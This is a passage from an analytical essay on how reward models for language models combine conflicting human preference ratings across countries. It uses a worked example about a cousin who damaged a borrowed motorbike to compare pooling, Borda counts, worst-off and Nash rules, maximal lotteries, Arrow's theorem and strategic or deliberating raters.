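The last step of training can then magnify the majority's lead. Suppose the original language model gives A and B equally often, and let τ be the penalty for moving away from that model. The trained model answers A 68% of the time when τ is 1 and 95% of the time when τ is 0.25. The strict raters are a fifth of the pool, but at τ = 0.25 people who ask about the motorbike get the strict answer one time in twenty.

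Pooling ratings also distorts the weights a reward model gives to intent and outcome. Suppose raters choose between a harsh and a mild answer about an accident, and again about a failed attempt. A majority, 80% of the raters, picks the harsh answer 20% of the time for the accident and 80% of the time for the failed attempt, while the minority does the reverse. From the accident to the failed attempt, the log-odds of picking the harsh answer rise by 2.77 for the majority and fall by 2.77 for the minority. The pooled rates are 32% and 68%, a rise of only 1.51. A model trained on the pooled ratings therefore treats failed attempts as worse than accidents, but only about half as strongly as most of its raters do.

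A pooled rate also doesn't show what produced it. A rate of 68% could come from these two groups, from a pool in which everyone leans slightly towards A, or from one in which everyone firmly prefers A but 64% of the clicks are random. A pooled reward model can't distinguish an even split from general indifference. It can distinguish an even split from full agreement, because full agreement produces a large score gap and an even split produces none. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) is therefore too strong in saying that a pooled reward model cannot distinguish full agreement from an even split.

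### Strength of feeling

If 60% of raters choose A with probability 0.9 and the other 40% choose it with probability 0.001, the pooled rate is 0.54, and a reward model fitted to the pooled ratings scores A 0.16 higher than B. Fitting the groups separately gives gaps of +2.20 and −6.91. Their weighted average is −1.44, which favours B.

The two methods disagree because a probability can't fall below zero, while the size of a gap has no limit. If the minority had chosen A with probability 0.1 instead of 0.001, its gap would have been −2.20, less than a third of the size, but the pooled rate would have risen only from 0.54 to 0.58. Compared with always choosing A, a minority of 40% can lower the pooled rate by at most 40 points, and choosing A with probability 0.1 already lowers it by 36.

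Whether this is a fault depends on whether a larger gap means a stronger feeling. A gap measures how consistently people choose. A rater might pick B 999 times out of 1,000 because excusing the cousin outrages her, or because her family has a rule that borrowers pay, which she applies without much feeling. Even if the gap did measure strength of feeling within a group, a gap of 2 might reflect different strengths of feeling in different countries.

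*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a company that trains a chatbot to help American students apply to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Because every customer's clicks count equally, the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This saves the majority a little reading, but a poor student may miss information she needs to afford college.

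Researchers can ask raters directly how strong their preferences are. Kirk and colleagues used a slider partly to do this, but they acknowledge that slider scores are harder to compare between people than simple choices. The MultiPref dataset also records the strength of each preference, and four people judge every pair of answers. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), its official labels combine the four judgments by majority vote, which discards the strength ratings.

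Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that without extra information of this kind, no amount of anonymous comparison data can in general show which answer has the highest average value to the raters. They also found that pooling does rank answers by average value if individual differences act like random noise with the same distribution for every answer. This condition might hold for small differences of taste in wording, but it is less likely to hold for liability, because people from the same place may all lean the same way on the same answers.

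Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the pooled reward model as the preferences of a "mythical user" and compare the answer this user would choose with the best possible answer for real users on average. In the worst case, the best answer is worth at least about β times as much as the mythical user's choice, and at most on the order of β² times as much, where β measures how reliably people pick the answer they like more. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because no method can guarantee a ratio below about half of β when each person gives only one comparison.

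It helps to know which choices came from the same person. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, report that under fairly mild conditions two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the types of rater in the pool. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) instead calls for rankings of three or more answers, and Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, also argue for three-way comparisons. Either approach might work in the motorbike example, because a rater who puts C above A and A above B has probably separated repair from blame, and a single choice could not show that.

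### How a second choice can win

With three answers, pooling can favour one that most raters would reject in a direct comparison. Suppose that 55% of raters prefer A, then C, then B, and that 45% prefer C, then B, then A. Each row shows how often an answer wins:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: excuse him | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B: fully liable | 45% | – | 0% | 22.5% |
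| C: not to blame, owes the repair | 45% | 100% | – | 72.5% |

A majority of raters prefer A to B and A to C, but C has the highest average win rate because everyone prefers it to B. If raters see every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are 1.52 for C, 0.99 for A and 0 for B. The reward model therefore predicts that 63% of raters prefer C to A, when only 45% do.

The last column of the table is each answer's Borda count, the chance that a random rater prefers that answer to a random rival. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a pooled reward model ranks answers by their Borda counts whenever its input omits something that affects the ratings. They call the missing information hidden context. It can be the rater's country, income or instructions.

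The proof follows from how training settles. The adjustments to an answer's score balance only when its average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate:

average of 1/(1 + exp(−(r_y − r_z))) over rivals z = average of P(y over z) over rivals z

The right side is the Borda count of answer y. The left side rises whenever y's score rises. So an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

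This theorem is much older than chatbots. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry, who assumed that a single set of scores lay behind everyone's choices. Later writers dropped that assumption, and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to RLHF. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) then extended it to direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

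A rule that favours C may seem attractive because no rater in the example puts C last, but critics of the Borda count object that it rewards bland answers over ones that some people love and others hate. The winner also depends on which answers the developers happen to show. If A and C appear equally often as candidates, C gets the top score only when B makes up more than a tenth of the candidates, because C gains its lead by beating B. Below a tenth, A comes first, even though the raters' preferences are the same. Collecting more ratings doesn't remove this dependence. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which raising one unpopular answer's share from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two.

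The same problem occurred in a survey of 5,101 Americans about whether they would consider an electric car. The Borda count put "not too likely" first, although it was only the second or third preference of each political group. A moderate change in how often each option appeared as the alternative in a comparison changed the winner.

Raters could also exploit the rule. In the motorbike example, if A's supporters pretended to prefer B to C, C's average would drop from 72.5% to 45%, and A would win with 55%. One rater who sees a few random pairs is unlikely to change the result this way, but an organised group might.

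According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers replace the individual choices on each pair of answers with the majority's choice before training. The reward model then ranks answers by how many of these comparisons they win, so A comes first with two. Whether the model learns to excuse the cousin or to ask him to pay for the repair can therefore also depend on this step, even if the raters and their opinions stay the same.

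All of this assumes unlimited data and a separate score for every answer. A real reward model scores answers from shared features. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof, in a simplified model, that the best-fitting scores can then favour one answer even when every rater prefers the other. This can happen because the features that distinguish the two answers matter more in other comparisons. The proof doesn't establish how common such cases are.

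### Disagreement, error and instructions

So far we have assumed that every rater understands the case and chooses the answer she means to. Real raters sometimes misread, get bored or click the wrong button. Showing raters the same comparison more than once helps to distinguish error from disagreement. A rater who changes her answer is careless or close to indifferent, whereas two raters who consistently give different answers disagree.

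D3CODE has many ratings per comment, and raters agreed little, even with others in their own region. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, raters within a region scored between 0.09 and 0.14, and their agreement with raters elsewhere was 0.09 to 0.11. The difference was largest in sub-Saharan Africa, with 0.14 inside the region and 0.10 outside it. Region matters a little, but most of the variation comes from individuals, from error or from the comments themselves. Davani and colleagues chose many of the comments because earlier raters had disagreed about them, which lowers all of these figures.

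In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) compared the choices of PRISM participants in seven countries with the scores of a general reward model. They acknowledge that a disagreement between the two may come from culture or from error. Because they assume that more of the extreme disagreements are errors, they give those the least weight. This is sensible for stray clicks, but someone who believes in strict liability would also disagree sharply with a reward model that had learned to excuse accidents, and the method would give her choices the least weight where she disagreed most.

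Raters' comprehension is hard to check by asking them. Davani and colleagues let raters mark a comment as one they didn't understand. People in North America, Oceania and Western Europe did so about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the Chinese-speaking and neighbouring countries. All the comments were in English, so if this option measured only comprehension, we would expect the opposite pattern. Native speakers may have been more willing to admit that a comment made no sense. A separate check removed anyone who misjudged even one of five plainly inoffensive comments.

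Translation is another source of error. *PALMs* (2026) machine-translated the Hindi, Portuguese, French and Italian parts of Community Alignment into English to compare countries without comparing languages. A translator that turned "he owes the repair" into "he is at fault" would erase the difference between answers C and B, and the error would look like a cultural preference.

If the ratings instead stay in their original languages, a pooled reward model isn't given the rater's country but is given the language of the question, so it could learn to favour C in Hindi and A in English. An Indian who writes in English would still get the score that suits American raters. The model might also rely too heavily on language. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, found that most reward models they tested relied more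 on surface features, such as the language or an explicit cultural label, than on the cultural content of an answer.

Different instructions can make raters disagree even when they share the same values. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with an Anthropic dataset in which raters had judged half of the pairs of answers by which was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. They trained a reward model to estimate a range of scores for each answer, without including the rater's instruction in its input. The answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness ratings and 77% for the harmlessness ratings, but 53% when the researchers mixed the two.

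The mixture also affected safety. On pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies, a standard reward model trained on harmlessness scored the harmful answer higher 4% of the time, compared with 25% for one trained on the mixed ratings. Raters who decide for themselves whether "better" means fairer blame or a fairer settlement could cause similar errors in a reward model. Davani and colleagues gave half of their raters a definition of extreme offensiveness and let the others use their own. That design would suit the study of blame.

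### Measuring the weights

A study of intent and outcome weights could start from the four-way grid used in the psychologists' stories. In a story where Cindy orders Valerie a cocktail, each rater would read one of the four versions and choose between the same two answers, one condemning Cindy and one excusing her. Only the intention and the outcome would change between versions, so the wording of the answers couldn't explain differences in the raters' choices. Each rater would judge several stories.

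Suppose raters in an imaginary country choose the condemning answer at these rates:

| | No harm follows | Harm follows |
|---|---|---|
| Cindy means no harm | 5% | 30% |
| Cindy means harm | 60% | 90% |

On the score scale, these rates are −2.94, −0.85, 0.41 and 2.20. Bad intent adds 3.35 when no harm follows and 3.04 when it does, so the intent weight averages 3.2. The same calculation gives an outcome weight of 1.9. If the 30% and 60% were swapped in a second country, its weights would be swapped too. A reward model trained on equal numbers of raters from both countries would learn 2.6 for each weight. It would give an accident and a failed attempt the same score, although raters in both countries judge them differently.

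With real data, researchers would fit all the countries together:

log-odds of condemning = α_c + β_c·I + γ_c·O + δ_c·I·O + rater + story

Here c is the country. I is +½ if the agent meant harm and −½ if not, and O is coded the same way for whether harm occurred. α_c is the country's general harshness, β_c is its intent weight, γ_c is its outcome weight, and δ_c shows whether intent matters more when harm follows. The equation's last two terms allow for strict individuals and for stories that everyone condemns. Researchers could test whether the weights depend on the culture as a whole or on the situation by letting β and γ also vary with the kind of harm.

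Researchers could feasibly collect enough choices. With 200 for each version, the intent weight in the example would have a margin of error of about ±0.4, and somewhat more after allowing for each rater judging several stories. Zhang, Milli and colleagues have already run a survey in a suitable form, showing hand-picked, professionally translated answers to nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in five countries.

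The design would need several checks:

- **Understanding.** After each choice, raters say whether the agent meant harm, how careless she was and how bad the result was. If these questions came first, they might change the choice, as the questions about thoughts did on Yasawa. Researchers shouldn't simply discard people who call an accident partly deliberate, since that may be how the case looks to them.
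- **Instructions.** Some raters choose the better answer, while others judge blame, punishment or repair. If two countries differ only under the vague instruction, they may be answering different questions.
- **Language.** Bilingual raters in one country get the story in a randomly chosen language. In India, a difference between the Hindi and English versions would point to translation, or to the language bringing different norms to mind.
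- **Error.** Raters see a few cases twice. Careless clicking in one country would shrink both of its weights, so the ratio between them is safer to compare than their size.

Researchers could then have a reward model score both answers to each version of the same stories, and subtract the excusing answer's score from the condemning answer's. The changes in this gap between versions are the model's intent and outcome weights, on the same scale as the raters'. For a model trained on pooled ratings, researchers could compare these weights with those of each country in the pool to see which country's balance of intent and outcome the model comes closest to.

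## Rules for combining raters who disagree

A single model could not follow every country's intent and outcome weights at once, even if researchers measured them exactly. Its developers need an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns conflicting ratings into one score or choice. Pooling everyone's ratings is one such rule, although it looks like ordinary curve-fitting.

The motorbike case shows how much depends on the rule. Suppose two groups of raters score the three answers like this:

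| | A: excuse him | B: fully liable | C: not to blame, owes the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent-weighting raters | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Outcome-weighting raters | −2 | 2 | 1 |

The groups have different favourites, but both find C acceptable. Intent-weighting raters make up 80% of the pool. We assume for now that a point means the same thing in both groups.

### One rater, one vote

The simplest rule gives each of the n raters equal weight and averages their scores, where s_i(y) is rater i's score for answer y:

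score(y) = (1/n) · Σ s_i(y)

A scores 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−2) = 1.2, B scores −0.4 and C scores 1.0, so the model learns to excuse the cousin. C scores 1 under any weighting because both groups give it 1. A scores highest only if intent-weighting raters have more than 75% of the weight, and B scores highest only if they have less than a third.

This rule gives the raters the highest average satisfaction and weighs every rater's opinion equally. But the same raters tend to lose each time. A rater who loses the vote about the motorbike will probably also lose the votes about borrowed ladders and broken phones.

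Standard preference training doesn't quite follow this rule, because it counts clicks instead of raters. If the outcome-weighting raters worked longer hours and supplied half the comparisons, they would hold half the weight and C would win. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, correct for this by first averaging over each rater's own comparisons:

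loss = Σ w_i · (average loss on rater i's comparisons) / Σ w_i

The loss measures how badly the model predicts the choices. If every w_i is 1, all raters count equally. Other values can make the pool resemble a wider population.

### Weighting by population or country

Sana and colleagues used these weights to make PRISM's international raters resemble American adults. They set quotas for seven characteristics, including religion, education and age, and ran the kind of lottery used to select citizens' assemblies. In one version they drew a panel of 145 from the 1,394 raters and trained only on the panel's choices. In the other they kept all the raters and set w_i to rater i's chance of being drawn.

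GPT-5.2 then judged the models' answers to 3,000 questions against 75 principles. The principles came from a separate exercise in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for AI. The reweighted model beat a model trained on the whole unweighted pool 52% of the time, and the panel model beat that same unweighted model 62% of the time.

The large difference between the two versions is odd, because Sana and colleagues prove that reweighting has the same training objective as the average panel. They may have drawn a good panel by chance. The panel model also had a tenth of the data for the same number of training steps, so it trained on each comparison about twenty times instead of twice. With shorter training, the panel model still came first, by a slightly smaller margin. Only 56 of the 145 panel members came from the American part of the study, so most were people elsewhere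 who matched Americans on the quota characteristics. The researchers acknowledge that quotas are imperfect proxies for values.

For a multinational model, developers could weight countries equally or by population. Suppose each group in the example comes from a different country. Equal weights give A 0, B 0.5 and C 1.0, so C wins. If the outcome-weighting country has four times the other's population, population weights give A −1.2, B 1.4 and C 1.0, so B wins, and each answer has now won under some rule with the same ratings.

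Weighting countries equally protects small countries, but it gives each of their inhabitants far more say than an inhabitant of a large country. Weighting by population gives each person equal say, but it lets a few large countries decide most questions. It also magnifies sampling errors. If fifty raters represent a billion people, a few unusual raters can change the result.

### Averaging separate group rewards

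Developers see clicks, not scores. They can reweight the clicks and fit a single reward model, or fit a separate reward model r_g for each group and average the results:

R(y) = Σ w_g · r_g(y)

The two methods agree in this example, but they can disagree because pooling limits the influence of a very consistent minority. Separate reward models preserve strong minority preferences and let developers see a disagreement before averaging it away. However, they need enough comparisons from every group and a way to identify each rater's group.

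*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) gives each rater a separate, compact reward model, so developers can change the aggregation rule without altering the rest of the system. They could then easily run several rules on the same ratings and examine the questions where the rules give different answers.

### Maximising the worst-off group's score

Another approach judges each answer by the group that likes it least:

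R(y) = min over groups of r_g(y)

The lowest scores are −2 for A, −1 for B and 1 for C, so this rule picks C, as equal weights did. Now suppose intent-weighting raters dislike C and score it −0.5 instead of 1:

| Rule | A | B | C before | C after | Winner before | Winner after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater, one vote (80/20) | 1.2 | −0.4 | 1.0 | −0.2 | A | A |
| Equal countries (50/50) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | C | B |
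| By population (20/80) | −1.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | B | B |
| Worst-off group | −2 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 | C | C |

B now wins under equal weights, because outcome-weighting raters like it more than intent-weighting raters dislike it. C still wins under the worst-off rule, because for every other option, some group dislikes it more than any group dislikes C.

The rule protects any group, however small, from an answer it hates. But it ignores everyone except the least satisfied group. A third group that scored the answers −5, −4.9 and −5.1 would alone make B win, though it hardly cares which answer the model gives.

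*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) applied the worst-off rule to language models, using GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different tastes. A single pooled reward model predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time when the groups were equal in size, but only 42% of the time, worse than guessing, when the first group was ten times larger. The researchers then trained a language model under each rule and compared its answers with the original model's. In one of three tests, the model trained under the worst-off rule won 57.5% of comparisons for the majority and 60% for the minority. With the ten-to-one mix, the model from pooled training won 55% and 45%. The other two tests showed the same pattern. Each test used only 50 prompts, so any single win rate could be off by about 14 points.

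The majority lost nothing in these tests, perhaps more because of the groups' tastes than because of the rule. In a smaller experiment from the same paper, the majority wanted cheerful film reviews and the minority wanted short ones. One review can satisfy both groups, which isn't possible when some raters want an answer about the motorbike to excuse the cousin and others want it to hold him fully liable.

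The rule in *MaxMin-RLHF* also compares each group's average score over everything the model writes, not its score for each answer, which allows a model to give different answers to the same question. In the changed example, a model that gave A 43% of the time and B 57% of the time would give both groups an average score of 0.29, which is higher than the −0.5 that one group gets from C. The rule would then select a model that leaves to chance whether the cousin owes everything or nothing.

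### A test with countries as groups

*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) compared the average and worst-off rules with countries as the groups. The questions came from Pew surveys of global opinion and covered topics such as Germany's influence in the EU, not blame. A separate model predicted how each country would answer. The language model ranked the options, and its reward from a country depended on how closely its ranking matched that country's.

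The researchers also tried an adaptive rule that gives more weight to countries the model has served badly so far. Each weight is proportional to exp((1 − h_g)/0.1), where h_g is a running average of country g's rewards. A country that trails another by 0.05 gets about 1.65 times the weight. The table gives the average over countries and the lowest country's score, both out of 1, on questions held back from training:

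| Model | Before | Average rule | Worst-off rule | Adaptive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.339, lowest 0.329 | 0.469, lowest 0.359 | 0.475, lowest 0.420 | 0.511, lowest 0.461 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.461, lowest 0.450 | 0.526, lowest 0.417 | 0.451, lowest 0.431 | 0.536, lowest 0.487 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.360, lowest 0.351 | 0.416, lowest 0.353 | 0.422, lowest 0.409 | 0.442, lowest 0.429 |

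The Llama results show the expected trade-off. Compared with the average rule, the worst-off rule raised the lowest country's score by 0.014 but lowered the average score by 0.075. Both rules left the lowest country's score below its level before this stage of training.

For the other two models, the worst-off rule beat the average rule even on the average. That shouldn't happen if training works well, because the average rule is designed to maximise the average, so some of these differences probably come from how well the training went. The models are also tiny by current standards, and the scores have no margins of error. In a second task, predicting what share of a country would choose each option, the worst-off rule left the lowest-scoring country slightly worse off than the average rule did for two of the three models. The adaptive rule did best in both tasks, which is encouraging, but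 I would not expect the exact numbers to carry over to questions of blame.

Developers don't have to choose between the extremes. Srewa and colleagues also describe a formula from earlier work by Park and colleagues that covers everything in between:

R(y) = (1/α) · ln(average over groups of exp(α · r_g(y)))

As α approaches zero, this becomes the plain average, and with a large negative α it becomes the worst-off rule. In the changed example, the winner switches from B to C when α falls below about −0.3. A large positive α picks the option with the highest score from any single group. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) warn in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* that this may neglect underrepresented groups.

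### When scores can be compared

All of these rules weigh one group's points against another's, which makes sense only if both groups' points are in the same unit. If the outcome-weighting raters in the original example clicked so carelessly that their scores shrank to a quarter of their size, to −0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, A would then win under equal weights, with 0.75 to C's 0.625, though nobody's opinion had changed.

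Ranking answers by their average score doesn't require raters to share a zero point. Adding four points to all of the outcome-weighting raters' scores raises every answer's average by two and doesn't change their order. The same addition would change the result under the worst-off rule. Those raters would now score A at 2, and the lowest scores would be 2 for A, −1 for B and 1 for C, so A would win.

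This matters because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. Before developers apply the worst-off rule, they have to choose one, such as the score of each group's favourite answer, the score of its least favourite or its average score. C wins under all three choices here, even after the change, but in some other cases the winner will depend on the choice. Developers could also rescale every group's scores to run from 0 to 1. That assumes every group cares equally, so a country where hardly anyone minds about motorbikes would count as much as one where people feel strongly about them.

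Multiplying the groups' scores, which economists call Nash welfare, requires no common unit, because doubling one group's scores doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but the products are 4 and 3, so multiplication favours the answer that suits everyone. In the motorbike case, if each group's least favourite answer counts as zero, A and B both get a product of 0 and C gets 2 × 3 = 6. The choice of zero still matters, and a group can veto an answer by scoring it zero.

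### Voting rules

Voting rules use only the order in which each rater ranks the answers, so raters' scores don't have to be comparable. Intent-weighting raters rank A first, then C, then B, and outcome-weighting raters rank them in the opposite order. If 80% of raters are intent-weighting and 20% are outcome-weighting, A beats both B and C by 80 to 20. If countries get equal weight, every pairwise contest is a tie, so rules that count these contests produce no winner. Their result also stays the same if intent-weighting raters lower C's score from 1 to −0.5, because the order doesn't change.

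Real clicks contain a little more information, because people choose less consistently between answers they like about equally. If raters click as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, weighting countries equally gives C an average win rate of 59%, compared with 47% for B and 44% for A.

Majority preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose three countries have equal weight. One prefers A, then C, then B; another prefers C, then B, then A; the last prefers B, then A, then C. Two of the three prefer A to C, two prefer C to B, and two prefer B to A, so whichever answer the model gives, a majority would prefer a different one.

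Maximal lotteries deal with such cycles by choosing probabilities instead of a single answer:

choose p to maximise the minimum over q of Σ p(y) · q(z) · M(y, z)

M(y, z) is the share of raters who prefer y to z minus the share who prefer z to y, and q is any rival lottery, meaning a set of probabilities over the answers. No q can beat the chosen lottery on average. In the three-country cycle, each answer gets a probability of one third. If one answer beats all the others, as A does with the 80/20 split, it gets a probability of 100%. Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to language models by training a model against rival versions of itself.

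Distortion is the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average satisfaction the trained model delivers. Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning keeps this ratio to about β/2 in the worst case. A higher β means that raters more reliably pick the answer they prefer. No method that uses one anonymous comparison per person can guarantee a lower ratio. At β = 5, a rater picks the best possible answer over the worst 99% of the time, yet no such method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best achievable average.

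When developers add the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, the distortion of standard preference training can grow exponentially with β, and for some ways of pairing up answers it can have no limit. Direct preference optimisation has the same problem, while Nash learning keeps its guarantee. These are worst cases, so they don't show how much satisfaction users of a typical chatbot lose.

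A rule can do well on average and still serve one group badly. With the 80/20 split, the maximal lottery always gives A, which outcome-weighting raters score at −2. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, similarly found that when they used these lotteries to rank language models, the winners could do very badly for some groups of users. They propose a version of the lottery that maximises the worst result over plausible changes in the mix of raters.

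Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object to winner-takes-all results. If 50.1% of raters prefer A to B, both standard training without a penalty and Nash learning always give A, and a tiny shift in opinion would switch every answer to B. They would rather have each group's favourite appear roughly in proportion to the group's share of raters. If 80% of raters preferred A and 20% preferred B, exact proportionality would mean giving A 80% of the time and B 20%. Anonymous comparisons aren't enough to work out the exact shares, so their method estimates which shares fit the data.

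Proportionality works badly in the motorbike case. Intent-weighting raters would get an average of 1.4 and outcome-weighting raters −1.2, whereas C would give both groups 1. Two people with identical wrecked motorbikes could also get opposite verdicts. The rule seems better suited to matters of taste, such as how formal an answer should be.

Pooling is also sensitive to how often each answer appears, and a language model may write the same answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives each answer less weight the more similar answers there are. Developers then have to decide what counts as similar, and software may score "he owes the repair" and "he is liable for the damage" as more alike than a family member would.

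### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can have every property people would reasonably want. Take at least three answers and a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into one consistent shared ranking. It can't meet all of these conditions:

- **Unanimity.** If every rater prefers A to C, the shared ranking puts A above C.
- **Independence.** Whether A ranks above C depends only on how raters rank those two.
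- **No dictator.** No single rater's ranking always becomes the shared one.

Majority voting can fail to produce a consistent ranking, because majorities may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Pooling all raters' comparisons to train one reward model follows the Borda count in the ideal case. The Borda count violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, because adding or removing B can change whether A or C ranks higher.

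Writers on AI often overstate the theorem by citing it as proof that fair aggregation is impossible. Gârbacea uses it to argue that no way of combining preferences is neutral, but concedes that its conditions don't transfer directly to reward models. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likewise calls such results "suggestive but not directly dispositive".

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. An average of comparable scores meets all three conditions, because A's lead over C depends only on the scores for A and C. How much the theorem constrains developers therefore depends largely on whether they trust scores from different countries to be comparable. The theorem also doesn't cover lotteries, because they don't produce a ranking.

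Reward models used in practice can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the other, because they score answers from shared features. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a proof that they can also fail to produce a ranking that a majority of raters supports on every pair of answers, even when their features could represent that ranking.

### Strategic raters

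Raters who understand a rule may try to exploit it. In the original example, outcome-weighting raters could report a score of −4 for A instead of −2. A's average would fall from 1.2 to 0.8, and C would win. They could also exaggerate without entering scores, by rejecting A every time when their honest choice would sometimes be to accept it. A reward model fitted to their group would then infer a larger gap.

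The worst-off rule is just as easy to manipulate. If intent-weighting raters falsely scored both B and C at −5, A's lowest score would be −2 and the others' would be −5, so A would win.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proved that a single dishonest rater can make one existing method almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating her views on a feature that nobody, including her, cares about. But with ten raters, any method that never rewards lying must in some cases achieve at most a tenth of the best possible average. This follows from an old result about voting, which shows that the only rules that never reward lying either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options.

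They propose a compromise that estimates how much each rater values each feature of an answer and takes the median. An extreme claim moves a median very little. Under some restrictive assumptions, raters then have little to gain from lying, and the results approach the best possible as the numbers of raters and comparisons increase. But in the motorbike case the median rater weighs intent, so the raters who weigh outcome would have no effect on the result, whether they lied or answered honestly.

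### Who draws the groups

The results of equal group weights and the worst-off rule both depend on how developers draw the boundaries between groups. If they divide the outcome-weighting country into three regions and give each region the same weight as the intent-weighting country, outcome-weighting raters hold 75% of the weight. The averages are then −1 for A, 1.25 for B and 1 for C, so the winner changes from C to B.

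Dividing a group into identical parts does not change the result under the worst-off rule, but recognising a new faction can change it. Suppose a few outcome-weighting raters think repair is not enough and score C at −2. While they belong to the larger group, its average hides their low score. If they are recognised as a separate group, the lowest group scores become −2 for A, −1 for B and −2 for C, so B wins. Any organised minority would have a reason to seek this recognition, and developers who wanted B could grant it.

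Individual raters could also cheat. If countries count equally, raters could give their ratings more weight by falsely claiming to live in a country with few raters. Sana and colleagues placed no quotas on people who answered "Other" or "Prefer not to say". This was practical, but it means a rater could avoid a quota by withholding an answer.

Countries are a crude way to group people by how they assign blame, because individuals within a country differ so much. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a system with records of people's actual choices can treat two groups alike where those choices differ little. *MaxMin-RLHF* uses raters' choices to form the groups. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts her choices, refits the models, and repeats. After four rounds it had correctly sorted all the simulated raters, who had clear-cut tastes.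 Real raters might end up grouped by whether they like long answers rather than by how they assign blame, and raters who wanted their own group could coordinate their choices to get one.

### Deliberation before rating

Raters could also discuss a case before they score it. Discussion can change their scores, but they may still disagree afterwards, so an aggregation rule is still needed. If discussion persuaded intent-weighting raters that paying for a repair is not an admission of guilt, their score for C might rise from 1 to 1.5. C would then average 1.4 and beat A even with one rater, one vote.

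The best evidence for deliberation comes from questions with right answers. Averaging the conclusions of small discussion groups gives better estimates than averaging individual answers. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, found a similar benefit when language models discussed tasks such as sports forecasting, but only if the groups contained different models. Nobody can check a verdict about the cousin against a known answer, so agreement about it may only mean that some people gave in.

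One small exercise suggests that discussion can lead raters to drop distinctions they make when working alone. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) describes annotators who labelled sentences for prejudice against autistic people. Working alone, half of them marked certain sentences as ableist but not anti-autistic. As a group, they dropped that category and labelled the same sentences explicitly anti-autistic. A panel discussing the motorbike could similarly stop distinguishing between owing a repair and being at fault.

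Simulated discussion is a poor substitute for discussion among people. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave groups of language models the opening answers of people in 100 human groups. The model groups reached full agreement more often than the human groups, by 34 to 44 percentage points. Models may also distort a real discussion when they summarise it. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites evidence that their summaries systematically underrepresent minority views.

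A cheaper option is to ask raters for their reasons. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) tested an interface in which people wrote down the ideal answer to a contested request and the considerations that should govern it. Only five computer science students took part, so the test shows little about ordinary raters. But a rater who wrote "he should pay, though it wasn't his fault" would show developers that she separates compensation from blame, which they couldn't learn from her choice of answer alone.

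### Stating both norms or asking

The developers could also add a fourth answer, D, which explains that some families would expect a careful borrower to pay and others would not. Halpern and colleagues mention related options, such as showing several answers side by side or writing a statement that different groups can accept. Under one rater, one vote, D wins only if its average score is above 1.2, and raters who want a verdict may find it evasive and score it lower. Pooling could instead overrate D, since it tends to reward answers that few people reject. A model might then learn to list everyone's norms when the user wanted advice.

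The model could instead ask what the family usually expects, then give the answer that fits. If each group got its favourite answer, scored 2, asking would be worthwhile under one rater, one vote as long as the nuisance of being asked lowered the score by less than 0.8 points. Raters would have to judge the whole exchange, because if they saw only the model's first reply, they would be comparing a question with a finished answer.

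The user is also a party to the dispute. He owns the motorbike, so he has a reason to say that borrowers in his family always pay, and his cousin isn't there to object. If the two grew up in different countries, each may sincerely describe a different rule. A model that asks only the owner and applies his rule favors him. If the model explains both rules instead, the cousins can discuss them.

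## Regional fine-tunes and country-conditioned reward models

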